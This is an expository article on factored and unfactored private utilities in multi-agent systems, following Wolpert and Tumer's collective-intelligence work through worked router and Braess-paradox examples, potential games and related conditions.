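# Factored and unfactored private utilities: when an agent's own gain also raises a global objective

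## Private utilities, world utility and the design problem

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers, or agents, acting in one environment. An agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software, as long as it chooses actions to increase some quantity, called its private utility and written $g_i$ for agent $i$. The system's designer usually cares instead about the world utility $G$, which scores the behaviour of the whole system. Both utilities depend on the joint state $z$, which records what every agent is doing. A private utility is factored if $G$ also rises whenever the agent raises that utility by changing only its own actions. It is unfactored if some such change can lower $G$. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, developed the idea with colleagues from 1999 onwards, as part of a theory of how to build large systems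 out of self-interested learning programs.

### Two routers and a shared queue

A router is a machine that passes packets of data along a network towards their destination. Many real networks use some form of shortest-path algorithm: each router keeps a table of the cheapest known route to every destination, where "cheap" usually means "quick", and sends its packets that way. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, consider two source routers, X and Y, with one packet each. X can send its packet through intermediate router A or B, and Y can send through B or C, so the two packets can meet only at B. (The same little network appears in a NASA technical report from the start of the programme, Tumer and Wolpert (1999), *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*.)

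Write $V_A(n)$ for the delay per packet at A when $n$ packets are there, and likewise for B and C. With $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ packets at the three routers, the total delay is

$$n_A V_A(n_A) + n_B V_B(n_B) + n_C V_C(n_C).$$

Less delay is better, so $G$ is minus this sum. Under a shortest-path algorithm, $g_X$ is minus the delay of X's own packet alone, which is $V_A(1)$ if the packet goes to A or $V_B(n_B)$ if it goes to B. So $g_X$ omits the delay of Y's packet at B, which X's choice can lengthen.

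Two decision rules follow. Let $k$ be the number of packets that Y has at B, either 0 or 1. If X looks after its own packet, it uses A when

$$V_A(1) < V_B(k + 1).$$

If X looks after the total, it uses A when

$$V_A(1) < V_B(k + 1) + k\,[V_B(k + 1) - V_B(k)].$$

The right-hand side of the second rule is the total delay that X's packet adds at B, which is its own delay plus any increase in Y's. When Y has gone to C, $k$ is zero, both right-hand sides equal $V_B(1)$, and the rules agree. They can differ when Y is at B. Suppose that a lone packet takes 5 milliseconds at A, 7 at C and 2 at B, and that two packets at B take 4 each. With Y at B, X compares 5 with 4 under the selfish rule and picks B. Under the other rule, X compares 5 with 4 + (4 − 2) = 6 and picks A. Choosing B would shorten X's delay by 1 millisecond but lengthen Y's by 2.

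| X's route | Y's route | X's delay | Y's delay | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | C | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| A | C | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Wolpert and Tumer studied an idealised algorithm that uses the true delays instead of the out-of-date estimates real routers work from. The disagreement remains, so poor information does not explain it. It also remains when X sends very little traffic. In that limit the selfish rule compares $V_A(0)$ with $V_B(k)$, while the rule for the total compares $V_A(0)$ with $V_B(k) + k V_B'(k)$, where $V_B'$ is the rate at which delay at B grows with load. X's traffic then slows Y's packets only slightly, but X's own stake shrinks in proportion, so the side effect never becomes negligible by comparison.

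This table illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The delay that X imposes on Y is an externality, an effect on others that the actor does not count. X's switch from A to B while Y stays at B is a unilateral change, in which one agent changes its choice and the others keep theirs. This change raises $g_X$ by 1 and lowers $G$ by 1, so $g_X$ is unfactored. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest private utility given the others' choices. For both X and Y, the best response is B whatever the other does.

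A joint choice is a Nash equilibrium when every agent is playing a best response to the others. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of policies in which no agent can improve its expected return by changing only its own policy. The only equilibrium in the table has both packets at B, with a total delay of 8, although 7 was possible.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from the bottom row of the table to any other row is a Pareto improvement. Moving from the equilibrium to the best total is not, because X loses a millisecond. None of the top three rows allows a Pareto improvement, so the designer cannot use that criterion to rank totals of 7, 8 and 9, but can rank them using $G$.

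So far the routers have calculated with known delays. The agents in Wolpert and Tumer's programme mostly use reinforcement learning instead, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. A learning router doesn't need $V_A$ or $V_B$. It tries both routes and comes to favour the one that has brought more reward. Which route that is depends on what the designer counts as reward. With learners, the joint state $z$ must also hold more than the current choices, and in the full theory it covers every agent at every time step, including the internal settings of its learning program.

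### Choosing the utilities instead of predicting the behaviour

Game theory, the mathematics of interacting decision-makers, normally takes the agents' utilities as given and works out what they will do. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer call this the forward problem. In the inverse problem, $G$ is given and the designer must find private utilities whose pursuit makes $G$ large. If each of the two routers counts only its own delay, the solution to the forward problem is the crowded equilibrium at B. One answer to the inverse problem is to have each router count the full extra delay its packet causes. Y still goes to B, but X now goes to A, and the total falls to 7.

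The programme's first general statement seems to be Wolpert and Tumer's draft *A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, dated 1 April 1999, which grew into a fuller report the same year, *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999). They used the name COIN, short for "collective intelligence", for a large set of interacting programs with little or no central communication or control, together with a world utility that rates the system's possible histories. By the time of Tumer and Wolpert's later overview, *A Survey of Collectives*, the term "collective" had replaced "COIN".

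Wolpert and Tumer had mostly engineered systems in mind, such as data networks, power grids, chemical plants and groups of planetary rovers. For the rovers, $G$ might be the quality of the scientific data they bring in. In another example, a constellation of communication satellites used a fixed routing algorithm. The learning agents could only feed that algorithm false reports of "ghost" traffic, packets that did not exist, to steer it away from routing mistakes. Agents have no natural interest in ghost traffic, so the designer has to invent a private utility that leads them to add only the ghost traffic that reduces the loss of important data.

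The 1999 report gives three possible obstacles to controlling all the agents from one computer. Communication with the centre may be too limited, the central processor may be too weak, or nobody may know what algorithm it should run. The load on the processor grows quickly with the number of agents. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, three robots have six actions each, so a single controller must choose among 6³ = 216 joint actions at every step, while three separate agents would each choose among six. With ten robots, the controller would face more than 60 million joint actions. Wolpert and Tumer do allow a processor to broadcast one message to every agent, but they rule out, or nearly rule out, a centre that sends different instructions to each.

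They were equally wary of detailed models. They described the conventional method as modelling the dynamics of the whole system and then tuning the interactions between components by hand, which was laborious and gave fragile results. Large systems are noisy, parts fail, and conditions drift from those the model was built for. Agents that model one another have the further problem that each must model the others' models of itself. A reinforcement learner avoids most of these problems by reacting to the rewards it actually gets.

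Early papers such as *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, assume essentially no knowledge of the system's dynamics and call for private utilities to be set and updated automatically, from $G$ and from what each agent can observe locally. The later survey accepts that a model-based approach may be better where designers can build a good model and have some control over the environment.

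Wolpert and Tumer hoped that work on the inverse problem would advance economics and biology as the design of steam engines had advanced thermodynamics. In their April 1999 draft, they cite the American economy of the 1990s and the Japanese economy of the 1970s and 1980s as an existence proof that the design problem has solutions. This overstates the case, because nobody had set the utilities of the people in those economies. And as Wolpert and Tumer point out, gross domestic product, the world utility in the example, is a measure applied from outside.

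Control engineers now work on the inverse problem under the name "utility design". *Distributed control and game design* (2019) defines it as choosing local utility functions that use only the information each agent has and whose equilibria perform as well as possible. The designer may know only the maximum number of agents in advance, and nothing about the resources or the agents' options. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), agents choose among resources, and each resource yields a welfare that depends on its value and on how many agents chose it. The designer again assigns local utilities to steer the agents towards a high total welfare. These definitions judge a utility by the equilibria it produces, whereas the NASA group was at least as concerned with whether agents could learn it.

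### Agents that arrive with preferences of their own

This design problem may sound like mechanism design, the branch of economics for which Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 prize in economic sciences. Mechanism designers look for "the best rules of the game" for reaching a given objective, in the words of the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* (2007). The two differ in what the designer can change. A mechanism designer writes the rules, but the players bring their own preferences, which the designer usually cannot see.

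The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) gives a small example of the resulting loss. Erika owns a piano worth $x$ to her and $y$ to Peter, and neither knows the other's figure. A sale is worth making whenever $y$ exceeds $x$. Suppose they name prices simultaneously and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. Erika does better by asking a little more than $x$, because the sales she loses were worth almost nothing to her and she gets a better price on the rest. Peter offers a little less than $y$ for the same reason. If both valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both use simple linear bidding rules, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when $y$ exceeds $x$ by more than a quarter. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism with voluntary participation can achieve larger expected gains.

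Much of mechanism design is concerned with incentive compatibility, which means setting the rules so that people benefit from reporting honestly. Machines may also report dishonestly if their owners have separate interests. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) explains that in engineering, too, any agent may misreport its private information to raise its own utility, so a planner who wants to maximise total welfare must first give the agents a reason to tell the truth.

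A designer who owns both routers has no such worry, because X has no hidden preference for B. Wolpert and Tumer write that in a COIN "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal", and conclude that auctions and other devices for eliciting honesty become unnecessary. Mechanism design often aims for a Pareto-optimal outcome, judged by the preferences the agents came with. Tumer and Wolpert argue that reaching such an outcome is of little value when $G$ was specified separately. The router table supports their argument, since three of its four outcomes are Pareto-optimal but only one has the lowest total delay.

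The two fields are less distinct than this suggests. Wolpert and Tumer's own examples include pilots, air traffic controllers and employees with stock options, and the designer can only add incentives to the preferences these people already have. Tumer and Wolpert count both situations as inverse problems. The designer's freedom to write $g_i$ is probably best treated as a matter of degree, complete for software under one owner and partial for people with interests outside the system.

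When the designer is completely free to choose the private utilities, the obvious choice is to give every agent $G$ itself, a design known as a team game. Tumer and Wolpert call this a trivial solution as far as equilibrium behaviour is concerned, but object that real systems are not at equilibrium. Agents have to reach it by learning, and a router that receives only the total delay of a network with thousands of other routers will struggle to tell how its own last choice affected that delay.

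## What it means for a private utility to be factored

A team game keeps selfish gains from lowering $G$, and so do many other private utilities. Wolpert and Tumer described all of them in their 1999 report. Their definition is a little stricter than the informal one at the start, because it covers losses and ties as well as gains.

### The sign condition

Take one agent, $i$, at one moment. Let $z$ be the joint state, and let $z'$ be any alternative in which only agent $i$ is in a different state at that moment. The private utility $g_i$ is factored at $z$ if, for every such alternative,

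$$\operatorname{sgn}[g_i(z') - g_i(z)] = \operatorname{sgn}[G(z') - G(z)].$$

The sign function, sgn, equals +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. So a unilateral change must raise both $g_i$ and $G$, lower both, or leave both unchanged. A system is factored when this holds for every agent.

The condition on ties matters when an agent's private utility is constant, say $g_i = 0$ whatever happens. The agent can never raise $g_i$, so it can never lower $G$ by raising $g_i$, and a definition limited to gains would count this useless utility as factored. The sign condition rules it out wherever the agent can affect $G$.

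The condition applies to changes by one agent at a time, regardless of how those changes affect the other agents' private utilities. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) say in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* that they chose both limits deliberately. They considered requiring instead that $G$ rise whenever every agent's private utility rises, but rejected this because such systems can still end up at a minimum of $G$.

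The other agents' states stay fixed only at the moment of the change. After that, those agents may react, and both utilities depend on the whole resulting history. If X switches routes and this leads Y to switch a second later, the delay from Y's switch counts in $G$, and $g_X$ has to move in the same direction as $G$. This is well defined because Wolpert and Tumer let $z$ include every physically relevant variable, so the states at one moment determine everything afterwards. Since an agent's state includes its learning program, a "change in agent $i$'s state" could be a different route for one packet or a different learning algorithm.

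A utility can be factored at one joint state and unfactored at another. In the router example, when Y is at C, switching X from A to B cuts X's delay from 5 milliseconds to 2 and the total delay from 12 to 9, so both $g_X$ and $G$ rise. When Y is at B, the same switch raises $g_X$ but lowers $G$.

Whether a private utility is factored also depends on the choice of $G$. Suppose the designer cares about the longest delay any packet suffers instead of the total. With Y at B, X's switch from B to A lowers the total from 8 to 7 but raises the longest delay from 4 to 5. A private utility that is factored for total delay is therefore unfactored for longest delay.

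If the 1999 condition holds at only one joint state, an agent that leaves that state can later raise $g_i$ while lowering $G$. Suppose an agent has three moves, for which $G$ is 1, 2 and 3 and $g_i$ is 1, 3 and 2, and it is now making the first. Switching to either of the others raises both utilities, so $g_i$ is factored at the current state. But switching from the third move to the second raises $g_i$ and lowers $G$. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, ruled this out by comparing every pair of moves open to the agent, with the other agents' moves held fixed. The two versions agree for a utility that meets the 1999 condition at every joint state.

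### Which utilities are factored

Checking every pair of moves would be hopeless in a large system. Theorem 1 of the 1999 report gives a test based on the form of the utility. Write $z_{-i}$ for everything that agent $i$'s move cannot change, meaning the past and the other agents' states at the moment of the move. Then $g_i$ is factored everywhere exactly when

$$g_i(z) = \Phi_i\big(z_{-i},\, G(z)\big)$$

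for some function $\Phi_i$ that is strictly increasing in $G$. In other words, once $z_{-i}$ is settled, $g_i$ is just $G$ on another scale. The scale can differ from agent to agent, and it can depend on what the others are doing.

To prove one direction, suppose $g_i$ has this form, and let agent $i$ change its state while $z_{-i}$ stays fixed. Then $G$ is the only input to $\Phi_i$ that can change. Since $\Phi_i$ is strictly increasing in $G$, $g_i$ rises, falls or stays the same exactly when $G$ does.

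For the other direction, suppose $g_i$ is factored. Fix $z_{-i}$ and take two values of agent $i$'s own state $z_i$ that give the same $G$. By the condition on ties, they also give the same $g_i$. Thus $g_i$ is a function of $z_{-i}$ and $G$ alone. That function must be strictly increasing in $G$, because a change of $z_i$ that raises $G$ also raises $g_i$. Without the condition on ties, this half of the theorem would fail.

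Wolpert and Tumer define "increasing" as having a positive derivative, which is slightly too strong, because the utility $G^3$ has zero derivative at $G = 0$ but still ranks outcomes exactly as $G$ does. Wolpert's 2003 version requires only that $\Phi_i$ be strictly increasing over the values $G$ takes, so it also works for agents with a few discrete moves.

A utility that has this form for every conceivable $z$ is factored whatever the system's dynamics. If the designer requires the form only for histories that can actually occur, more utilities qualify, but the designer must then know something about the dynamics.

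To illustrate the theorem, suppose agent $i$ has five moves and another agent's action $y$ is 4. One candidate for $g_i$ is $3G + 5y$, and the other is $G$ minus a penalty for agent $i$'s own effort.

| Move | $G$ | $3G + 5y$ | Effort cost | $G$ − effort cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| d | 7 | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| e | 9 | 47 | 6 | 3 |

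The utility $3G + 5y$ is factored. Agent $i$ cannot change $y$, so when it changes its move, this utility changes by three times the change in $G$. If $y$ were 10 instead of 4, every entry in the column would be 30 higher and their order would stay the same. This requires the other agent to choose $y$ at the same moment as agent $i$ moves. If $y$ were a later action and the other agent responded to a gain of 1 in $G$ by cutting $y$ by 1, agent $i$'s utility would change by 3 − 5 = −2.

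The utility with the effort cost is unfactored. Going from d to e raises $G$ by 2 but takes 4 more units of effort, so agent $i$ loses 2 and prefers d. Moves b and c also break the condition on ties, since they give the same $G$ but private utilities of 4 and 1, so the private utility can't be a function of $G$ and $z_{-i}$. A utility with an effort cost is factored only if the cost never changes how two moves compare. Going from a to b, for example, takes 1 more unit of effort but adds 3 to $G$, so both utilities rise.

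The designer could decide that effort is a real loss and subtract every agent's effort from the world utility. Agent $i$'s unchanged utility would then be factored, because it would differ from the new world utility only by the other agents' efforts.

Strictly, a utility is either factored or not, but some unfactored utilities are much worse than others. One of Wolpert's proposed measures of the degree of factoredness is the probability that a random change of move shifts $g_i$ and $G$ in the same direction. The five moves make ten pairs. When the private utility is $G$ minus effort, it changes in the same direction as $G$ for six pairs and in the opposite direction for three. Switching between b and c changes only the private utility. If that pair counts as a failure, the degree of factoredness is 0.6.

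### Intelligence

Real learning agents rarely find their best move, so the theory also needs a measure of how well an agent has done. Wolpert and Tumer call theirs "intelligence". The intelligence of agent $i$ for a utility $U$ is the share of its possible moves that would have done no better by $U$, given what the others did. In symbols,

$$\epsilon_{i,U}(z) = \int d\mu(z')\;\Theta\big[U(z) - U(z')\big],$$

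where $z'$ runs over the joint states that agent $i$ could have brought about by a different move, the weights $\mu$ add up to 1, and $\Theta$ is 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. With equal weights on the five moves in the table, move c has an intelligence of 0.6 for $G$, because a, b and c itself do no better.

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, treat an agent's intelligence as a percentile. Raw utility would be a poor measure because it depends on arbitrary units, and an agent may score badly only because the others left it no good options. The percentile does not distinguish skill from luck. An agent with an intelligence of 1 for its private utility is playing a best response, and if every agent has an intelligence of 1, the joint choice is a Nash equilibrium. The designer can also give weight only to moves that an agent actively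 considers, in which case the same condition defines what Wolpert and Tumer call an "effective Nash equilibrium".

In a factored system, an agent's intelligence for its private utility equals its intelligence for the world utility:

$$\epsilon_{i,g_i}(z) = \epsilon_{i,G}(z).$$

The two scores are equal because, by the sign condition, an alternative move does no better by $g_i$ exactly when it does no better by $G$, so both scores add up the same moves with the same weights. Move c scores 0.6 under both $G$ and $3G + 5y$, but only 0.2 under $G$ minus effort. Move d scores 1 under $G$ minus effort but 0.8 under $G$, so even an agent that perfectly maximised that private utility would miss a better move for $G$.

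When a private utility $g_i$ is factored, each of agent $i$'s moves has the same percentile rank for $g_i$ as for the global objective $G$, given the other agents' choices. A move at the 90th percentile for $g_i$ is also at the 90th percentile for $G$. This equality is probably more useful in practice than any statement about equilibrium, because the designer gets some benefit even from agents that find good moves but not the best ones. At a Nash equilibrium of a factored system, no single agent can raise $G$ by changing its move, though $G$ may still be below its highest possible value.

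Later papers turn the equality into the definition. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, call a system factored if every agent's two intelligences are equal at every joint move. This matches the sign condition because intelligence ranks an agent's moves in the same order as the utility behind it, provided every move carries some weight. They then place factoredness in what they call the central equation. Let $s$ stand for everything the designer sets, and let $\vec\epsilon_g$ and $\vec\epsilon_G$ list all the agents' intelligences for their private utilities and for $G$:

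$$P(G \mid s) = \int d\vec\epsilon_G\, P(G \mid \vec\epsilon_G, s) \int d\vec\epsilon_g\, P(\vec\epsilon_G \mid \vec\epsilon_g, s)\, P(\vec\epsilon_g \mid s).$$

The term $P(\vec\epsilon_g \mid s)$ describes how well the agents do by their own utilities, which depends on how easily they can learn. $P(\vec\epsilon_G \mid \vec\epsilon_g, s)$ describes how that success carries over to $G$, and $P(G \mid \vec\epsilon_G, s)$ describes how high $G$ is when each agent's move, taken singly, is good for $G$. If the private utilities are factored, success carries over completely because the intelligences $\vec\epsilon_g$ and $\vec\epsilon_G$ are identical. Factoredness does not directly make learning easier or reduce the risk of getting stuck at a mediocre value of $G$.

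### Gains that hurt other agents

When an agent's private utility is factored, a move that raises it can still lower other agents' private utilities. Suppose two agents choose $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1, and $G = x + y$. The agent that chooses $x$ has private utility $x - y$, and the other has $y - x$. These equal $G - 2y$ and $G - 2x$, so both are factored by Theorem 1.

Yet the two agents' interests are completely opposed, because their utilities always sum to zero. Each does best by choosing 1, and when both do, $G$ reaches its maximum of 2. Both private utilities are then 0, the same as if both agents had chosen 0 and $G$ were 0.

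Wolpert and Tumer write that a change that raises one agent's private utility can have "arbitrarily adverse" effects on other private utilities. They also allow the change to lower the same agent's utility for some other time. This may not matter for software, because a private utility is only a training signal and the designer wants $G$, but it matters more if the private utilities are people's pay.

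Wolpert and Tumer use employee pay as an example in *Optimal Payoff Functions*. Let $G$ be a company's bottom line and let each $g_i$ be an employee's performance-based pay. In a "factored company", anything an employee does that improves the bottom line also raises that employee's pay. They suggest that a chief executive could bring a company closer to being factored by granting stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price.

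The theorem shows that options fall short where the employee's pay stays flat while the company's value rises. For example, an option to buy at $100 is worth nothing on its last day, whether the share stands at $80 or $90. A plain share of the profits avoids this problem but not the effort problem. An employee who receives 0.01% of profits gets ten cents for raising them by $1,000. The pay is factored, but the employee also cares about the extra hour of work, and ten cents is unlikely to make up for it. Their actual utility is like the $G$-minus-effort column in the table.

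Wolpert and Tumer say that stock options usually work better in small companies because employees of large ones have trouble seeing their own effect on the share price. The tiny stake probably matters too, since even an employee who could see that effect perfectly would have little reason to work harder for ten cents.

### Potential games

Economists had a closely related idea by 1996, when Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published *Potential Games*. Under their definition, as restated in Yildiz's lecture slides, also titled *Potential Games* (2024), a function $P$ of the joint choice is an ordinal potential if, whenever any one agent alone changes its choice, that agent's utility rises exactly when $P$ rises.

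If $P$ is $G$, this definition is the sign condition. The definition mentions only rises, but it applies to every pair of choices in both directions, so the agent's utility also falls exactly when $P$ falls and stays the same exactly when $P$ does. Private utilities are therefore factored everywhere exactly when $G$ is an ordinal potential for the game they define. In a system that runs through time, an agent's "choice" is its whole state at the chosen moment, and the utilities are evaluated on the history that follows.

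*Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (2016) notes a "direct analogy" between the two ideas, but states the condition on local and global utility for any two joint actions, which is stricter than being factored. The utility $3G + 5y$ would fail this condition, because a joint change could raise $G$ by 1 and lower $y$ by 1, reducing the utility by 2. The match with ordinal potentials is exact only when a single agent changes its action.

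*Preference graphs* (2025) credits Monderer and Shapley with showing that every sequence of unilateral improvements in an ordinal potential game comes to an end. The same is true of a factored system with finitely many joint choices. Each improvement raises $G$, so the system can never return to an earlier joint choice, and it eventually runs out of new ones and stops at a Nash equilibrium.

The main difference is that a game theorist starts with the agents' utilities and looks for any potential, whereas a designer starts with $G$ and needs $G$ itself to be the potential. The selfish routers, for example, are playing a congestion game, a type of potential game that Robert Rosenthal introduced, in which the delay at each router depends only on how many packets are there. To compute the potential, we add up the delay per packet at each router with one packet there, with two packets, and so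 on up to the actual number, then sum over the routers and negate the total because delays are costs. Two packets at B add 2 + 4 = 6 to the total, so they contribute −6 to the potential.

| X's route | Y's route | Potential cost | Total delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 7 | 7 |
| B | B | 6 | 8 |
| B | C | 9 | 9 |
| A | C | 12 | 12 |

When one router switches, its own delay changes by exactly as much as the potential cost. With Y at B, X's switch from A to B saves it 1 millisecond, and the potential cost falls from 7 to 6. Each switch that shortens a router's own delay therefore lowers the potential cost, until both packets are at B, where it is lowest. The total delay is lower in the top row, however, so selfish routing is a potential game whose potential differs from the global objective. Yildiz also lists the prisoner's dilemma as a potential game, and there the players' selfish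 choices leave both worse off.

The routers' game is an exact potential game because the change in a router's own delay equals the change in the potential cost, rather than only sharing its sign. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) rearranges the definition of an exact potential game to show that each agent's utility equals the potential plus a term that does not depend on the agent's own choice. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) equivalently describes a potential game as the sum of two games, one in which the players have identical payoffs and a "non-strategic" one in which no player's own choice affects that player's payoff.

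Every team game is an exact potential game, with $G$ as the potential, but many exact potential games are not team games. The agents with utilities $x - y$ and $y - x$ have $x + y$ as an exact potential, although their payoffs sum to zero. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) also includes an example of a zero-sum potential game. Wolpert and Tumer are therefore wrong to use "exact potential game" as another name for a team game in the 1999 report and *Optimal Payoff Functions*, as is Wolpert in 2003.

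The slip does not affect the theorems, which use $g_i = G$ directly. But by giving the team game the name of a broader class, Wolpert and Tumer obscure the fact that their preferred alternatives, including the wonderful life utility, also produce games in that class. These alternatives are difference utilities, meaning that each is $G$ minus a term that agent $i$'s own action cannot change, so a system built from them is an exact potential game with potential $G$.

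The class of factored utilities is wider still. Monderer and Shapley also defined weighted potential games, in which each agent's utility changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential. The utility $G + 5y$ fits an exact potential game, and $3G + 5y$ fits a weighted one. $G^3$ always changes in the same direction as $G$ but not necessarily by a fixed multiple, so in general it fits only the ordinal definition.

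### Other uses of the word "factored"

"Factored" has a different meaning in the term "factored Markov decision process". A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from state to state. In the factored version, the modeller describes each state by several variables and records how each variable depends on a few of the others. This splits one large probability table into a product of small ones, which saves a great deal of space, since even twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million states. The model may have only a single agent, and "factored" here has nothing to do with whether that agent's utility agrees with anyone else's.

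Value factorisation, also called value decomposition, is easy to confuse with Wolpert and Tumer's idea because both involve many agents and a common goal. The agents usually share one reward, as in a team game. During training, a program learns a joint value for each combination of actions by combining separate values $Q_i$, one per agent, so that each agent can later act on its own observations. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the separate values. A later method, QMIX, combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when one of the $Q_i$ rises.

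Both methods aim to satisfy the individual-global-max condition, which holds when the agents reach the joint action with the highest joint value by each picking the action with its own highest $Q_i$. This condition concerns only the top choice, while the sign condition covers every comparison in which only one agent changes its action. The values $Q_i$ are also learned estimates, whereas a private utility is a goal that the designer assigns.

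Suppose the two routers choose simultaneously and neither sees the other's choice. The best joint choice is A for X and B for Y, so the individual-global-max condition holds if $Q_X$ is highest for A and $Q_Y$ is highest for B. But $Q_X$ cannot depend on what Y is doing, so it is still highest for A when Y is at C. In that case, switching X from B to A would raise $Q_X$ but increase the total delay from 9 to 12, so $Q_X$ would be unfactored as a private utility.

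## How a selfish improvement can lower the total

### When private utilities add up to the world utility

Private utilities can add up to $G$ without being aligned with it, because an agent can raise its own part of the sum while lowering another agent's part by more. The two routers are an example. Their private utilities add up to $G$, as Wolpert and Tumer point out, but when X joins Y at B, X saves one millisecond and Y loses two, so $G$ falls.

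Private utilities that add up to $G$ do have a weaker property, which Wolpert and Tumer call weak triviality. Let $z$ and $z'$ be any two joint states that the system's dynamics allow. The system is weakly trivial if

$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \text{ for every agent } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G(z) \ge G(z').$$

The condition is that $G$ cannot fall when no agent's private utility falls. The sum of the private utilities always meets this condition, because a sum cannot fall unless one of its terms does.

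Wolpert and Tumer considered weak triviality but rejected it before settling on factoredness. It covers only changes that harm nobody, and a selfish agent may make a change that helps itself but hurts another. The condition doesn't determine whether $G$ then rises or falls. In their example of rush-hour traffic, each driver's private utility is how quickly that driver arrives, and $G$ is the sum of these utilities, so the system is weakly trivial. A freeway with no carpool lanes or metering lights (signals that limit how fast cars join from a ramp) still clogs up, because no driver has a reason to leave room for the others.

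Weak triviality helps when agents can act only with the consent of everyone affected. In Wolpert and Tumer's example of a computerised market, each trader's utility depends only on the goods that trader holds, and $G$ increases with every trader's utility. If enforceable contracts guarantee that both sides gain from each trade, nobody loses, so $G$ never drops below its starting value. Drivers, however, can join a crowded road without the consent of the people already on it.

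A factored system need not be weakly trivial either. With the opposed utilities $x - y$ and $y - x$ from the previous section, moving both $x$ and $y$ from 1 to 0 lowers $G$ without lowering either private utility.

Wolpert and Tumer's alternative condition compares the agents' intelligences, the percentile ranks of their moves, instead of their private utilities. They call a system coordinated if $G(z) \ge G(z')$ whenever every agent's intelligence for its private utility is at least as high at $z$ as at $z'$. A designer can assume that competent learners will do about as well as the other agents' behaviour allows, even though their private utilities may not all be high.

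Traffic fails this test too. If all drivers behaved as if there were metering lights when there were none, each would pass up a quicker trip and so have a lower intelligence, yet traffic overall would flow better. The routers fail it in the same way. When both packets are at B, each router has an intelligence of 1. If X moves to A, its intelligence falls to 0.5, since one of its two moves would have been quicker, and Y's stays at 1, but the total delay still falls from 8 to 7.

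Coordination is a demanding condition. Every agent at a Nash equilibrium has an intelligence of 1, the highest possible, so every equilibrium of a coordinated system must reach the highest value of $G$ that the dynamics allow. The 1999 report leaves out the mathematics of coordination and covers factoredness instead.

### Six travellers and a new road

With the routers, one agent gained and the other lost. In a slightly larger network, a series of selfish gains can leave everybody worse off. Wolpert and Tumer take this example from a popular account of highway traffic, but the costs are the ones the German mathematician Dietrich Braess used in a 1968 paper, later translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005).

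Six travellers want to get from S to D. The upper route goes through U and the lower route through L. The cost of using a road, which might be time or money, depends on the number $x$ of travellers on it:

| Road | Cost to each traveller |
| --- | --- |
| S to U | $10x$ |
| U to D | $50 + x$ |
| S to L | $50 + x$ |
| L to D | $10x$ |
| U to L (new) | $10 + x$ |

Each traveller's private utility is minus that traveller's own cost, and $G$ is minus the total cost. Before the new road opens, three travellers take each route. Each traveller's cost is 30 on the road that costs $10x$ and 53 on the road that costs $50 + x$, for a sum of 83, so the total cost for all six is 498. No traveller gains by switching routes, because switching would raise that traveller's cost to 40 + 54 = 94.

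The new road opens a third route, S to U to L to D. Suppose one traveller on the upper route switches to it. The road from S to U still carries three people and costs 30. The new road costs 11 with one person on it, and the road from L to D now carries four people and costs 40. The traveller's total cost is 81, which is 2 less than before.

| Travellers | Cost before | Cost after | Combined change |
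| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one who switches | 83 | 81 | −2 |
| The two still on the upper route | 83 | 82 | −2 |
| The three on the lower route | 83 | 93 | +30 |

The two drivers who stay on the upper route each save 1 because there is one car fewer between U and D. The three on the lower route each lose 10 because there is one car more between L and D. The total rises by 26, to 524. The switcher's private utility is unfactored because this move raises it by 2 while lowering $G$ by 26.

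Each traveller on the lower route now has a cost of 93, and one of them can reduce it slightly by switching to the new road. That puts two people on each of the three routes. The roads that cost $10x$ then carry four people each, so the new route costs 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. The second switcher saves 1, and so does each of the two left on the lower route. But the first switcher's cost rises from 81 to 92, and the cost for each of the two on the upper route rises from 82 to 92. The total rises by another 28, to 552.

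| Upper, new, lower | Upper cost | New-route cost | Lower cost | Total cost | Potential cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 0, 3 | 83 | unused | 83 | 498 | 432 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 82 | 81 | 93 | 524 | 430 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 | 429 |

Here every trip takes 92, and nobody can shorten theirs by switching routes. A trip would take 93 for a traveller who left the new route for either old one, and 103 for one who left an old route. The last column gives the potential for congestion games from the previous section. With each switch, the potential falls by exactly the time the switcher saves, first 2 and then 1, while the total rises.

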